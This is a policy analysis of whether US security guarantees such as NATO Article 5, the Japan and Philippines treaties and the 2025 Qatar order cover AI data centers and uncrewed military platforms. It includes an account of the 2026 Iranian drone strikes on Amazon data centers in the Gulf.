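# Security Guarantees for Allied AI Infrastructure and the Risk of Escalation

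## What extended deterrence and AI-enabled military assets are

Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on the ally's behalf. The state that promises to respond is called the guarantor. Since the late 1940s the guarantor has usually been the United States, which has promised to help defend NATO members, Japan, South Korea and several other countries. Those promises were about territory and the people living on it. Some allies and partners now also host large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them private, and armed forces are buying drones and uncrewed vessels that depend on AI. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit American-owned data centers in the Gulf. A guarantor therefore has a practical reason to decide whether its promise covers these data centers, drones and vessels, including any in disputed territory.

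### Why it is hard to promise to defend someone else

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something they might want to do. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study by the American research organization RAND, distinguishes two methods, denial and punishment. Denial makes an attack fail or gain little, for example by placing an air-defense battery next to a data center or keeping spare machines elsewhere that can take over its work. Punishment threatens retaliation, which may hit something unrelated to the target of the attack. Most states use both. Some of the classic theorists thought denial more persuasive, because an attacker can see the batteries but has to guess whether retaliation will follow.

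Strategists use "credibility" to mean how likely the adversary thinks it is that the guarantor would carry out its threat. Few governments doubt that a country will fight for its own territory, but potential aggressors sometimes persuade themselves that it will abandon a distant ally.

During the Cold War, the problem concerned nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, defending Western Europe with nuclear weapons meant putting those cities at risk. Skeptics commonly asked whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, raised the matter with John F. Kennedy in Paris in 1961. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he began by arguing that, now that each superpower could destroy the other, the United States would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons.

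Kennedy replied that American troops were in Europe partly so that a Soviet attack there would be "physically and automatically an attack on the United States". He then asked how France, once it had its own bomb, would convince the Germans that it would use it for them. De Gaulle answered later in the conversation that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. He still thought the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory directly threatened. He politely told Kennedy that he believed his assurances, but asked whether anyone could be certain.

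Kennedy's argument depends on the guarantor having soldiers stationed in the allied country. A guarantor that would lose its own people in the first hours of an attack has much less freedom to stay out of the conflict, and the adversary knows it. The loss of a data center would not obviously make it as hard to stay out.

### How wars grow

A security guarantee can prevent a war or widen one, depending partly on whether anyone meant the war to grow. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, sorts escalation by whether it was intended.

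In the simplest case, deliberate escalation, a state crosses a line on purpose because it expects to do better that way. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses a line for the other. In 1950, United Nations forces expelled the North Korean army from South Korea and then advanced into the North. American officials considered whether this would bring China into the war and concluded that it would not. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realize that the warning had failed. Its army entered the war late that year, and the fighting continued for two more years. Later work on Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel, the old line between the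 two Koreas, rather than the approach to the Yalu River on the Chinese border, much farther north, as historians had long thought. Since historians misidentified the line for decades, it is not so surprising that generals missed it at the time.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority ordered. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

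Threats can deter only deliberate escalation. Information about which actions each side considers escalatory helps prevent inadvertent escalation, while training, reliable equipment and clear orders within one's own forces help prevent accidents. However, according to RAND research, measures that deter deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely.

A coverage declaration is an official statement that a guarantee applies to a named place, asset or kind of attack. A declaration covering data centers might deter a planned strike, and it would at least make clear to an adversary what the guarantee covers. It would not prevent a drone from straying off course, and it would probably make such an accident more dangerous because the guarantor would then have a public promise to keep.

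### Platforms, compute and inputs

An AI-enabled military asset is a weapon, sensor or command system that depends on AI, or the compute that runs that AI. Compute, broadly defined, includes the chips, data centers, power and cables used to train and run AI systems. Separating the data center from the inputs it depends on helps in deciding what to defend, because they differ in ways that affect a security guarantee.

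| Asset | Usual owner | Where it sits | Can it move? | Deaths from a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms: drones, uncrewed vessels | Armed forces | With the forces, often in or near contested air and water | Yes | Usually none aboard |
| Compute: data centers that train or run models | Private companies, mostly American | On land, inside one state's borders | The building cannot; chips and software can | Probably few |
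| Inputs: chip plants | Private manufacturers | For the most advanced chips, mainly Taiwan | Only by building a new one over years | Potentially many, since plants have large staffs |
| Inputs: undersea cables | Telecom and technology companies | The seabed, much of it outside any state's territory | No, but ships can repair them | None, as a rule |
| Inputs: power | Utilities, some of them state-owned, and data center operators | Near the data center or along the grid | Mostly not | Few on site; more if a blackout spreads |

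Platforms are the most familiar AI-enabled military assets. Armed forces own them, send them where they are useful and expect to lose some. They now operate without a crew, so a navy that loses a patrol boat loses money but no sailors, and it doesn't face the public demand for a response that sailors' deaths would bring.

It can be hard to say who the victim of an attack on a data center is. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A strike on one of their sites in an allied country would damage American property on that ally's territory, and many of the customers who lose service may be from other countries. The term "allied compute" covers all compute on the territory of an ally or partner, whoever owns it, but the ally's government and the American company that owns a site will not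 always want the same response.

Whether a site trains models or runs them also affects where it is best located and what happens if it is lost. Training, the long computation that produces a model, can happen far from the model's users. Running the finished model for users (inference) works better close to them because distance adds delay. Losing a training site mostly reduces future capability, while losing an inference site interrupts work in progress, which could include a military operation, unless another site has room to take over.

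Data centers are less immovable than they look, because their chips can be taken elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standard chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute China had.

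Data centers employ few people once they are running, and the Brookings researchers list limited job creation among the reasons American communities object to them. A strike could therefore destroy billions of dollars of equipment without killing anyone, and the guarantor would not face the pressure to respond that Kennedy's troops in Europe created. A strike during construction, when many workers are on site, could create that pressure.

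An attacker can take a large cluster offline by knocking out its cooling, transformers or generators, without touching the chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how states compete over AI and lists chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as things a rival can try to degrade. It describes several methods, including force, cyberattacks, economic pressure, and information campaigns that feed local resentment of data centers and the power and water projects that supply them. Most defense treaties apply only to an armed attack, and an information campaign against a power line would fall far below that legal threshold.

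### How large the sites are

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, call data centers attractive targets because they are large, fixed, expensive and dependent on local power, water and cables. Their argument holds up, but their claim that a training cluster of over 100,000 chips needs 150,000 megawatts does not. That would be about 1.5 megawatts per chip, enough to power more than a thousand American homes by their own conversion.

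Vogt and Kollars almost certainly meant 150 megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a little more than 200 megawatts. All the AI chips in the world together needed a little over 10,000 megawatts (10 gigawatts) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

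That is still a lot of electricity to bring to one place, and it is why these sites are so hard to hide.

### Where the world's compute is

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, largely from customs records, that about 72 percent of the AI compute put into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries. Applied to the world total of January 2026, that share would be about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, drawing slightly under 2 gigawatts.

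A count of known large clusters gives a smaller share for countries other than the United States and China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States had around 75 percent and China 14 percent, leaving about 11 percent for everyone else, including less than 5 percent for the European Union. The two methods measure different things, and both are incomplete. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because so little information comes out of China. Customs records are unreliable for chips that smugglers move on after arrival. Epoch's researchers found trade data consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Given these gaps, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of between a tenth and a fifth.

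Little of this remainder is in the territory of America's traditional allies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Britain, Germany and Japan play only marginal roles. As of June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues could find no major operating AI cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea, and all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic. Northern Europe is building data centers, including an 840-megawatt Google campus in Norway.

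The biggest plans are in Gulf states that are American partners but not members of an alliance like NATO. Epoch AI's list of clusters includes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates that the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with several American companies. If finished, it would draw more than twice as much power as the whole estimated remainder did at the start of 2026. Speed is a large part of the attraction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war with Iran, a big project took about 22 months in the Emirates, compared with 42 in Germany.

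Malaysia is the hardest case to classify. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) describes American and Chinese companies building in the same places there, especially Johor, across the water from Singapore. Alibaba's cloud unit alone runs six data centers in the country. Chinese firms also rent American chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2026 about 24 percent of China's computing capacity would come from remote access to data centers abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

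A promise to defend compute in Johor could thus mean defending machines on which Chinese companies train their models. The Malaysian government also lacks a full inventory. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's advanced chips and is adding data centers in the south of the island, away from the capital. Vogt and Kollars suggest that an invading force might want to seize those centers intact, so a guarantee would have to address capture as well as destruction.

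### What guarantors might do

The Brookings researchers expect that if training clusters accumulate abroad the way chip plants did in Taiwan, the United States could take on new security commitments to protect them. Should the United States and other guarantors extend their promises to data centers, chips and AI-enabled weapons on allied or disputed territory? Would doing so make an accidental war more or less likely?

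Some people think the guarantor should say openly that it will treat an attack on allied compute like any other attack on the ally. Others think it should keep the promise vague, so that an attacker has to worry and the ally cannot count on rescue. A third group would rather spend money on tougher and more scattered data centers, so that less depends on the guarantor's promise. A fourth thinks AI projects should stay open to attack, because a state that knows its rivals can sabotage its data centers has less reason to race for AI powerful enough to dominate them.

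## What existing security guarantees cover, including disputed territory

If Russia fired a missile at a data center in Norway, an existing treaty would oblige the United States to help. The same is true of a missile strike on a data center in Osaka or Manila. No major defense treaty mentions data centers, but these treaties cover armed attacks on an ally's territory, including any hospital, car factory or data center there, whoever owns it.

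Cases are harder to judge outside undisputed allied territory, or when the harm falls short of an armed attack. Coverage then depends partly on whether the guarantee applies to a place or to people and equipment, such as soldiers, ships and aircraft, which stay covered when they move. In disputed territory, a guarantor may be willing to defend a ship but not the reef next to it.

### Guarantees that attach to a place

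Under Article 5 of the 1949 *North Atlantic Treaty*, NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The area defined in Article 6 includes members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, and members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. Members' forces, ships and aircraft are also covered, but only in or near that area.

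Hawaii became an American state in 1959, but the allies never amended Article 6 to include it, as Fazio notes in *Collective Defence in NATO and the EU* (2026). An attack on a data center in Reykjavik would therefore trigger an Article 5 obligation, while an attack on one in Honolulu would not.

The obligation is also looser than commonly assumed. The State Department's original draft called for "such military or other action, as may be necessary". According to Fazio, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Tom Connally got the wording softened because Congress would not approve a text that implied an automatic commitment to war. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and several allies first wanted assurances that each country would decide the nature, scale and timing of its own response. If a missile destroyed a Norwegian data center, an American president could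 send air-defense batteries, impose sanctions or strike back, and any of these could satisfy the treaty.

The 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan sets a different test. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senkakus (Diaoyu/Diaoyutai) Dispute* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that Article V applies to an armed attack on either country "in the territories under the administration of Japan". Coverage therefore depends on who runs a place rather than who has the best legal claim to it.

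Two island disputes show that US recognition of sovereignty and treaty coverage do not always coincide. Russia controls a group of islands off Hokkaido that Japan calls the Northern Territories. In August 2026, the day after Vladimir Putin visited one of them, the American ambassador reaffirmed that the United States recognizes Japanese sovereignty there, as Gokce reported in *US reaffirms recognition of Japanese sovereignty over disputed islands after Putin visit* (2026). Japan does not administer those islands, so on its wording Article V does not cover them. For the Senkaku Islands, the United States takes no position on sovereignty but says the treaty applies.

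### How the Senkakus came to be covered

The Senkakus are eight uninhabited islets and rocks in the East China Sea, the largest a little bigger than New York's Central Park. Japan administers them, but China and Taiwan claim them.

The Senkaku Islands came under the US-Japan security treaty in May 1972, when the United States returned Okinawa to Japan. The 1951 peace treaty with Japan had given the United States control of Japan's southwestern islands, and in 1953 the American administration there issued a proclamation that included the Senkakus within its boundaries. The US Navy used some of the Senkakus as firing ranges and paid the Japanese owner's family $11,000 a year in rent. When the United States agreed in 1971 to return Okinawa, the two governments reused the 1953 boundaries and agreed that existing treaties between them, including the security treaty, would apply to everything returned.

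Both China and Taiwan had claimed the islands by then, and senators asked whether the United States was taking a side. Robert Starr, a State Department lawyer, replied in a letter that it was not. He explained that by handing back what it had received, the United States could neither add to the rights Japan had held before the occupation nor diminish anyone else's. Secretary of State William Rogers told the Senate that the agreement "does not affect the legal status of those islands at all". American governments have held this position for more than fifty years.

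They used to repeat it mainly when tensions rose. Hillary Clinton, as secretary of state, restated it during a flare-up in 2010. In 2012 Shintaro Ishihara, the governor of Tokyo, raised nearly $20 million to buy three of the islands. He wanted to build a telecommunications base, a port and a weather station there to demonstrate Japanese control. The national government feared escalation and bought the islands first. China responded with regular patrols by government ships, which it has kept up ever since.

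If the treaty covers what Japan administers, China can use patrols to try to show that it administers the islands too. Congress tried to address this weakness with a resolution stating that unilateral action by a third party would not affect American recognition of Japan's administration. Clinton adopted similar language in January 2013.

In April 2014 Barack Obama said in Tokyo that Article 5 covers "all territories under Japan's administration, including the Senkaku Islands". The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time a president had said so publicly. Obama told reporters the position was not new, and that he had stressed to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe the importance of not escalating the dispute. Donald Trump and Abe included the commitment in a joint statement in 2017, and Joe Biden repeated it in 2021, a week after taking office.

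The second Trump administration has kept the policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed it in a call with Japan's defense minister, The Japan Times (2025) reported in January. That November, during a quarrel between China and Japan over Taiwan, a State Department spokesperson said the US commitment to defend Japan, "including the Japan-administered Senkakus", was unwavering, according to The Japan Times (2025). The United States has since renewed its general commitment to defend Japan, including in a statement that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published in June. In August, The National Interest's *China's Senkaku Incursions Are Flying under US Radar* (2026) still described the policy on the islands as consistent, but argued that American officials pay too little attention to Chinese pressure there.

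Japan could build something like Ishihara's telecommunications base on an uninhabited rock and fill it with AI-run sensors, though nobody is going to build a large data center there. A territorial guarantee automatically covers whatever the ally later puts in the territory, which is somewhat less convenient for the guarantor than for the ally. The guarantee would therefore cover the base as soon as it opened, without any new declaration.

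### Guarantees that attach to things

Just Security's *The US-Philippines Defense Treaty and the Pompeo Doctrine on South China Sea* describes the main terms of the 1951 treaty between the United States and the Philippines, which covers more than territory. Under Article IV, each country would act to meet the common dangers of an armed attack on either of them in the Pacific area. Article V defines such an attack to include one on either country's metropolitan territory, on island territories under its jurisdiction in the Pacific, or on "its armed forces, public vessels ...".

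For decades the United States read the territorial part narrowly. Philippine troops occupy some of the Spratly Islands, a group of rocks and reefs in the South China Sea where China, Taiwan, Vietnam and Malaysia also have claims. In 1975, after Vietnam seized several of the islands, the Philippine government wanted to know whether the United States would help if Vietnam attacked its garrisons there. Loja and Bagares, in *Nothing-Burger?* (2024), reconstruct the answer from declassified cables, in which Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote that American commitments "do not repeat do not apply" to an attack on the Spratlys or on Philippine forces stationed there.

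Kissinger's reasons were that the Spratlys lay outside the territory that Spain ceded to the United States in 1898, which later became the Philippines, and that the Philippines had not claimed them when it signed the treaty.

The embassy in Manila had also raised the possibility that a Philippine navy ship might be attacked on the high seas while on its way to evacuate one of the garrisons. Kissinger did not deny that the treaty would apply in that case. Sailors could therefore have had American protection on the way to the reef but not after they landed.

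Cyrus Vance, Kissinger's successor, confirmed this approach in a 1979 letter. He defined the metropolitan territory by the treaties of 1898 and 1900, which leave out the Spratlys, but said that an attack on Philippine forces, ships or aircraft did not have to happen inside Philippine territory to be covered by the Mutual Defense Treaty.

Until 2019, it was unclear whether "Pacific" in the U.S.-Philippines defense treaty included the South China Sea, which lies on the other side of the Philippines from the open ocean. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then said that it did, so an armed attack there on Philippine forces, aircraft or public vessels would trigger the treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S.-Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines*, a 2023 fact sheet, extended the wording to both countries' coast guards and to "anywhere in the South China Sea".

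Lawyers disagree about whether "anywhere" includes the disputed islands. Just Security's article on Pompeo's statement interprets the statement as covering activities on the contested rocks and reefs. Loja and Bagares think the 1975 exclusion still stands, because no later statement has withdrawn it. In their view, the treaty covers a ship in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone (the belt of sea where the country has rights to resources), but not forces on a disputed island or in that island's territorial waters.

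The first reading fits the 2023 wording better, because soldiers on a reef in the South China Sea are armed forces in the South China Sea. But the Philippine government would be relying on an inference from a general phrase, against a specific exclusion that the United States has never publicly revoked. The case for covering an unattended radar or drone station would be even weaker, because the station would stand on land that the United States does not recognize as Philippine, with no soldiers there to trigger the rest of the treaty.

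Second Thomas Shoal shows how a guarantee that covers objects, such as ships, can apply in a disputed place. The Philippine Navy deliberately ran an old ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground there and keeps troops aboard. The shoal lies underwater at high tide, so no country can claim it as territory. The ship is still a naval vessel, and Loja and Bagares accept that the treaty covers it and its crew.

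Coverage has not led to American military action there. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard personnel, some allegedly carrying machetes, boarded Philippine navy boats at the shoal, and a Filipino serviceman lost a thumb. The Philippine government decided that this was not an armed attack. Another clash in July 2026 injured a Philippine serviceman. The American statements reported in the Daily Tribune's *US Condemns China Over Ayungin Shoal Clash* (2026) condemned China and expressed support for the Philippines but did not call the incident an armed attack.

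The treaty does not define "armed attack", and the two governments may understand the term differently. Most countries reserve it for force above a certain level of gravity. The United States has historically applied it to any illegal use of force by another state, which would in theory make its guarantees easier to trigger. In practice, American officials have not been eager to conclude that an armed attack has occurred when the ally has not done so.

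### Cyberattacks and attacks in space

The original treaties described attacks by armies, ships and aircraft. Governments have since extended them to other kinds of attack by announcing how they interpret the existing text, without amending it.

At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO leaders declared cyber defense part of collective defense. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, would decide case by case when a cyberattack would lead to the use of Article 5. In April 2019, American and Japanese ministers agreed that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, be an armed attack under Article V of their security treaty, and that their governments would consult and decide case by case.

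In 2021 NATO leaders extended similar language to space, announcing that attacks to, from or within space could lead to the use of Article 5, with the council again deciding case by case. In January 2023 American and Japanese ministers made a matching statement about Article V of their countries' security treaty.

None of the four statements sets a threshold in deaths, cost or duration. Neither a hacker nor the Norwegian government could learn from them how long a Norwegian data center would have to be offline before NATO called the hack an armed attack. The Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained* notes that members could by consensus treat a large cyberattack as grounds for invoking Article 5. A major cyberattack on Albania, a NATO member, raised that prospect in 2022, but the alliance did not invoke Article 5.

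The geographic limits still apply. Fazio cites an argument by the legal scholars Aurel Sari and Hitoshi Nasu that Article 6 may restrict protection for satellites, because it covers members' forces only in and around the treaty area. Satellites spend much of their time above other parts of the world.

The Philippines has a weaker guarantee. The 2023 guidelines commit it and the United States to prepare together for threats in cyberspace and space and for "gray-zone tactics", meaning coercion that stays below the level of armed conflict. However, the sentence about what would trigger the treaty mentions only armed attacks on forces, ships and aircraft.

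If the United States and its allies wanted to declare that their security guarantees cover compute, these statements would be the obvious model. Allied governments could announce in a communiqué that an attack on an ally's data centers might, in certain circumstances, lead to the invocation of Article 5. This would add nothing to the law on missile strikes against allied soil, and an attacker might even infer that such strikes had not been covered before.

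### The Qatar order

On September 29, 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order guaranteeing Qatar's security. Israel had bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar's capital, twenty days earlier, and Qatar's government wanted to know what protection it gained by hosting a large American air base. The order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, commits the United States to treating any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security.

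The order's phrase "critical infrastructure", which has no equivalent in the three treaties, is probably a weaker precedent for guarantees covering data centers than it first appears. A gas terminal or data center in Doha is on Qatari territory, which the order already covers. The phrase could matter offshore, for example if someone attacked a gas platform or an undersea cable beyond Qatar's territorial waters. It might also strengthen the argument that a destructive cyberattack was covered. However, the order does not define critical infrastructure, and the attack would still have to be an armed one.

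| Guarantee | What an attack must hit | What the United States has promised | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1949 | Members' territory in Europe and North America, or their forces, ships and aircraft in and near it | Such action as it deems necessary | Treaty |
| Philippines, 1951 | Philippine territory, or Philippine forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | To act to meet the common dangers, under its constitutional processes | Treaty |
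| Japan, 1960 | Either country, in territories under Japan's administration | To act to meet the common danger, under its constitutional processes | Treaty |
| Qatar, 2025 | Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | All lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary | Executive order |

On paper, the American promise to Qatar is at least as strong as the other guarantees. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Order Pledging to Defend Qatar's Security* contrasts it with recent agreements with Bahrain and Ukraine, which commit the United States only to consult those countries about an attack. The Qatar order also directs the Pentagon to maintain joint contingency plans with Qatar.

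The executive order on Qatar has a much weaker legal footing than a treaty. The Senate never voted on it, though in 1969 the Senate resolved that a promise to use American forces for another country's defense requires a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses. The order also omits the reference to constitutional processes that the Japanese and Philippine treaties include to acknowledge Congress's role in decisions about war. Qatar promised nothing in return, at least publicly. Any president can revoke the order by signing another one, whereas a NATO member must give a year's notice before leaving.

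Whether the order binds the United States under international law is disputed. It is not an agreement between states, so the law of treaties does not govern it. But in 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop nuclear tests in the Pacific, because France had intended those statements to be binding. Just Security's article on Qatar points out that the order repeatedly uses "shall", which lawyers often take as a sign of intent to be bound. However, the order ends with a clause denying that it creates any right enforceable against the United States. That clause is standard in executive orders and mainly concerns lawsuits, so it doesn't settle whether the order is binding under international law.

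The legal question has limited practical importance, since no court could make a president fight for Qatar. The air base at Al Udeid is probably a stronger safeguard than any legal argument, because a president who wants to keep the base has a reason to keep the order in force. The war with Iran tested the promise within months.

Other Gulf governments did not get the same promise. When Trump signed the order, CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* described it as unprecedented for an Arab country. Officials expected Saudi Arabia to get a similar promise that November, but it got an agreement on defense cooperation instead.

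### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains that several governments first signed in December 2025, is an agreement about economic security. The signatories intend to coordinate on chips, minerals, energy and investment, and to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure away from untrusted owners and suppliers. The declaration contains no promise to defend anyone and has no counterpart to Article 5, so a signatory whose data center came under missile attack would have to rely on whatever other guarantee it had.

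### What the guarantees leave out

**Sabotage and hacking below an armed attack.** In December 2024, power and data cables in the Baltic Sea were damaged, and European governments opened an investigation. NATO members have not treated incidents like this as armed attacks. Some commentators argue that the European Union's mutual defense clause could cover them because it refers to "armed aggression" instead of "armed attack". Fazio disagrees, arguing that the EU and NATO clauses should have the same threshold because both refer to the same article of the United Nations Charter.

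Sabotage that cut the power to a Finnish data center would probably fall into this gap too. Finland could still ask for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which requires only that a member feel threatened. Poland did so in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace, and NATO responded by strengthening air defenses along its eastern flank. Such a response is useful, but an attacker who expects only consultations may well try again.

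**American-owned data centers in countries without a treaty.** The largest example is the 5-gigawatt campus planned in the United Arab Emirates, which has no defense treaty with the United States. American ownership does not make up for that. The treaties protect property on allied territory, whatever the owner's nationality, and government property such as warships. A private data center in the Emirates is not on allied territory and does not belong to any government's armed forces. The United States might well retaliate for an attack on one, but it has not promised to.

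Malaysia is in a similar position. Its main multilateral defense arrangement, with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, commits the members only to consult if someone attacks Malaysia or Singapore. The United States is not a member. None of the data centers in Johor has an American guarantee, whether the customers training models there are American or Chinese.

**Uncrewed craft in disputed waters.** The Philippine treaty covers "public vessels or aircraft" and does not require anyone to be aboard, so a Philippine Navy drone boat should count. It is less clear whether ramming or seizing one would be an armed attack. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized a US Navy underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The United States protested, and China returned the drone within a week. Neither government treated the seizure as an armed attack.

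Japan's treaty has a larger gap because it applies only in territories under Japanese administration. Japan and China disagree about their maritime boundary in the East China Sea. China has built gas platforms near the line Japan claims, and some carry military-grade radar, according to The National Interest. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how far the treaty would apply to a conflict over that boundary. The U.S. guarantee would cover a Philippine drone boat in the South China Sea but might not cover a Japanese one watching the platforms.

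**An ally's military workloads in a third country.** Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections like those of an embassy. The agreement does not make the site Estonian territory, but NATO's guarantee would cover an attack there anyway because Luxembourg is also a member.

It would matter a great deal if the country hosting the servers had no defense treaty with the United States. Suppose Japan's armed forces ran a targeting model on rented servers in Singapore. Destroying those servers could hurt Japan's defenses more than sinking a ship, but the attack would be outside the territory that Japan administers. The Philippines could at least argue that servers running its military software were part of its "armed forces" in the Pacific. That would stretch the wording of a treaty written in 1951,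 and the United States has never said whether it would agree.

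## The attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

### The insurance argument

Three days before the war with Iran began, Semafor reported that several Gulf governments were betting Washington would back their security if they became important enough to companies like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. "AI is the mother of all insurance policies", said Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations.

The Gulf states gave a lot in return for American protection. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the combined commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to American-linked technology at roughly $2.5 trillion. According to the Asia Society, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also cut ties with Huawei, a Chinese alternative to American suppliers, in exchange for permission to buy advanced Nvidia chips.

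This is the argument Kennedy made to de Gaulle, applied to machines instead of soldiers. A guarantor that owns something valuable in a country has a reason to care when someone attacks it. Semafor called the argument untested and pointed out that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had arguably won their recent security agreements with Washington through ordinary lobbying rather than AI investment.

### The first strikes

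On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and at neighbors that host American bases. The Signal's *Iran Says It Will Attack US Tech Companies in Middle East* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates among these neighbors.

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on a public cloud, a computing service that any customer can rent.

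Amazon first said that "objects" had struck its Emirati site and caused a fire, as Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported. The company did not mention drones for almost 36 hours, according to The Stack. It then described structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers that are meant to fail separately, so a customer with copies in two zones can keep operating after a fire in one. The Emirati region had three zones, and the drones crippled two. The third kept working, although some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two, according to the Amazon notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Separate zones protect well against accidents, which seldom happen in two places on the same morning, but an attacker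 can hit several zones at once.

The damage disrupted about 60 AWS services in the first days, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours.

Accounts of what happened in Bahrain differ. Amazon said a drone struck close to its facility, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts the site as one of three that Iran struck. Amazon is in the best position to know where the drone landed, but its account does not show whether the drone was aimed at the data center and narrowly missed or was aimed at something else.

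RUSI's researchers think it highly likely that the strikes on Emirati data centers were deliberate, because Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data center is a large building. They suggest Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to learn whether the sites supported its enemies' forces, and to disrupt daily life. They also think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites.

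Nobody outside Iran seems to know who ordered the strikes. It could have been the surviving leadership or a junior commander acting alone. RUSI's researchers consider the difference largely irrelevant to the strategic logic of the strikes, but it matters a good deal to a guarantor, because a threat aimed at a government may do little to restrain a local commander whose supreme leader has just been killed.

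### Bank Sepah and the target lists

Early on March 11, a missile hit a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's data center. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) said the strike destroyed it while the bank was processing pay. An Iranian news agency cited by CGTN (2026) described the building only as administrative.

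CSIS says the missile strike disrupted military salaries and mentions that online banking went down. The strike may have caused only part of this disruption. According to The Jerusalem Post, an apparent cyberattack had already disrupted Bank Sepah and another state bank the day before.

Iran's military command threatened economic and banking interests linked to the United States and Israel, presenting the threats as a response to the Bank Sepah incident. Two days later, a drone hit Dubai's financial center and caused minor damage to one building, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Bank Sepah incident cannot explain the Amazon strikes, which came ten days before it.

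Also on March 11, a news outlet affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. CSIS counts six IBM facilities, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. RUSI notes that the targets included offices as well as infrastructure.

At the end of March the Guards threatened companies instead of individual sites. News reports usually give the number as 18. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) describes all 18 as American, while UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* lists 17 American companies and G42, the Emirati company building the 5-gigawatt campus. UA.News is probably right, since the Asia Society also describes G42 as the only non-American company named.

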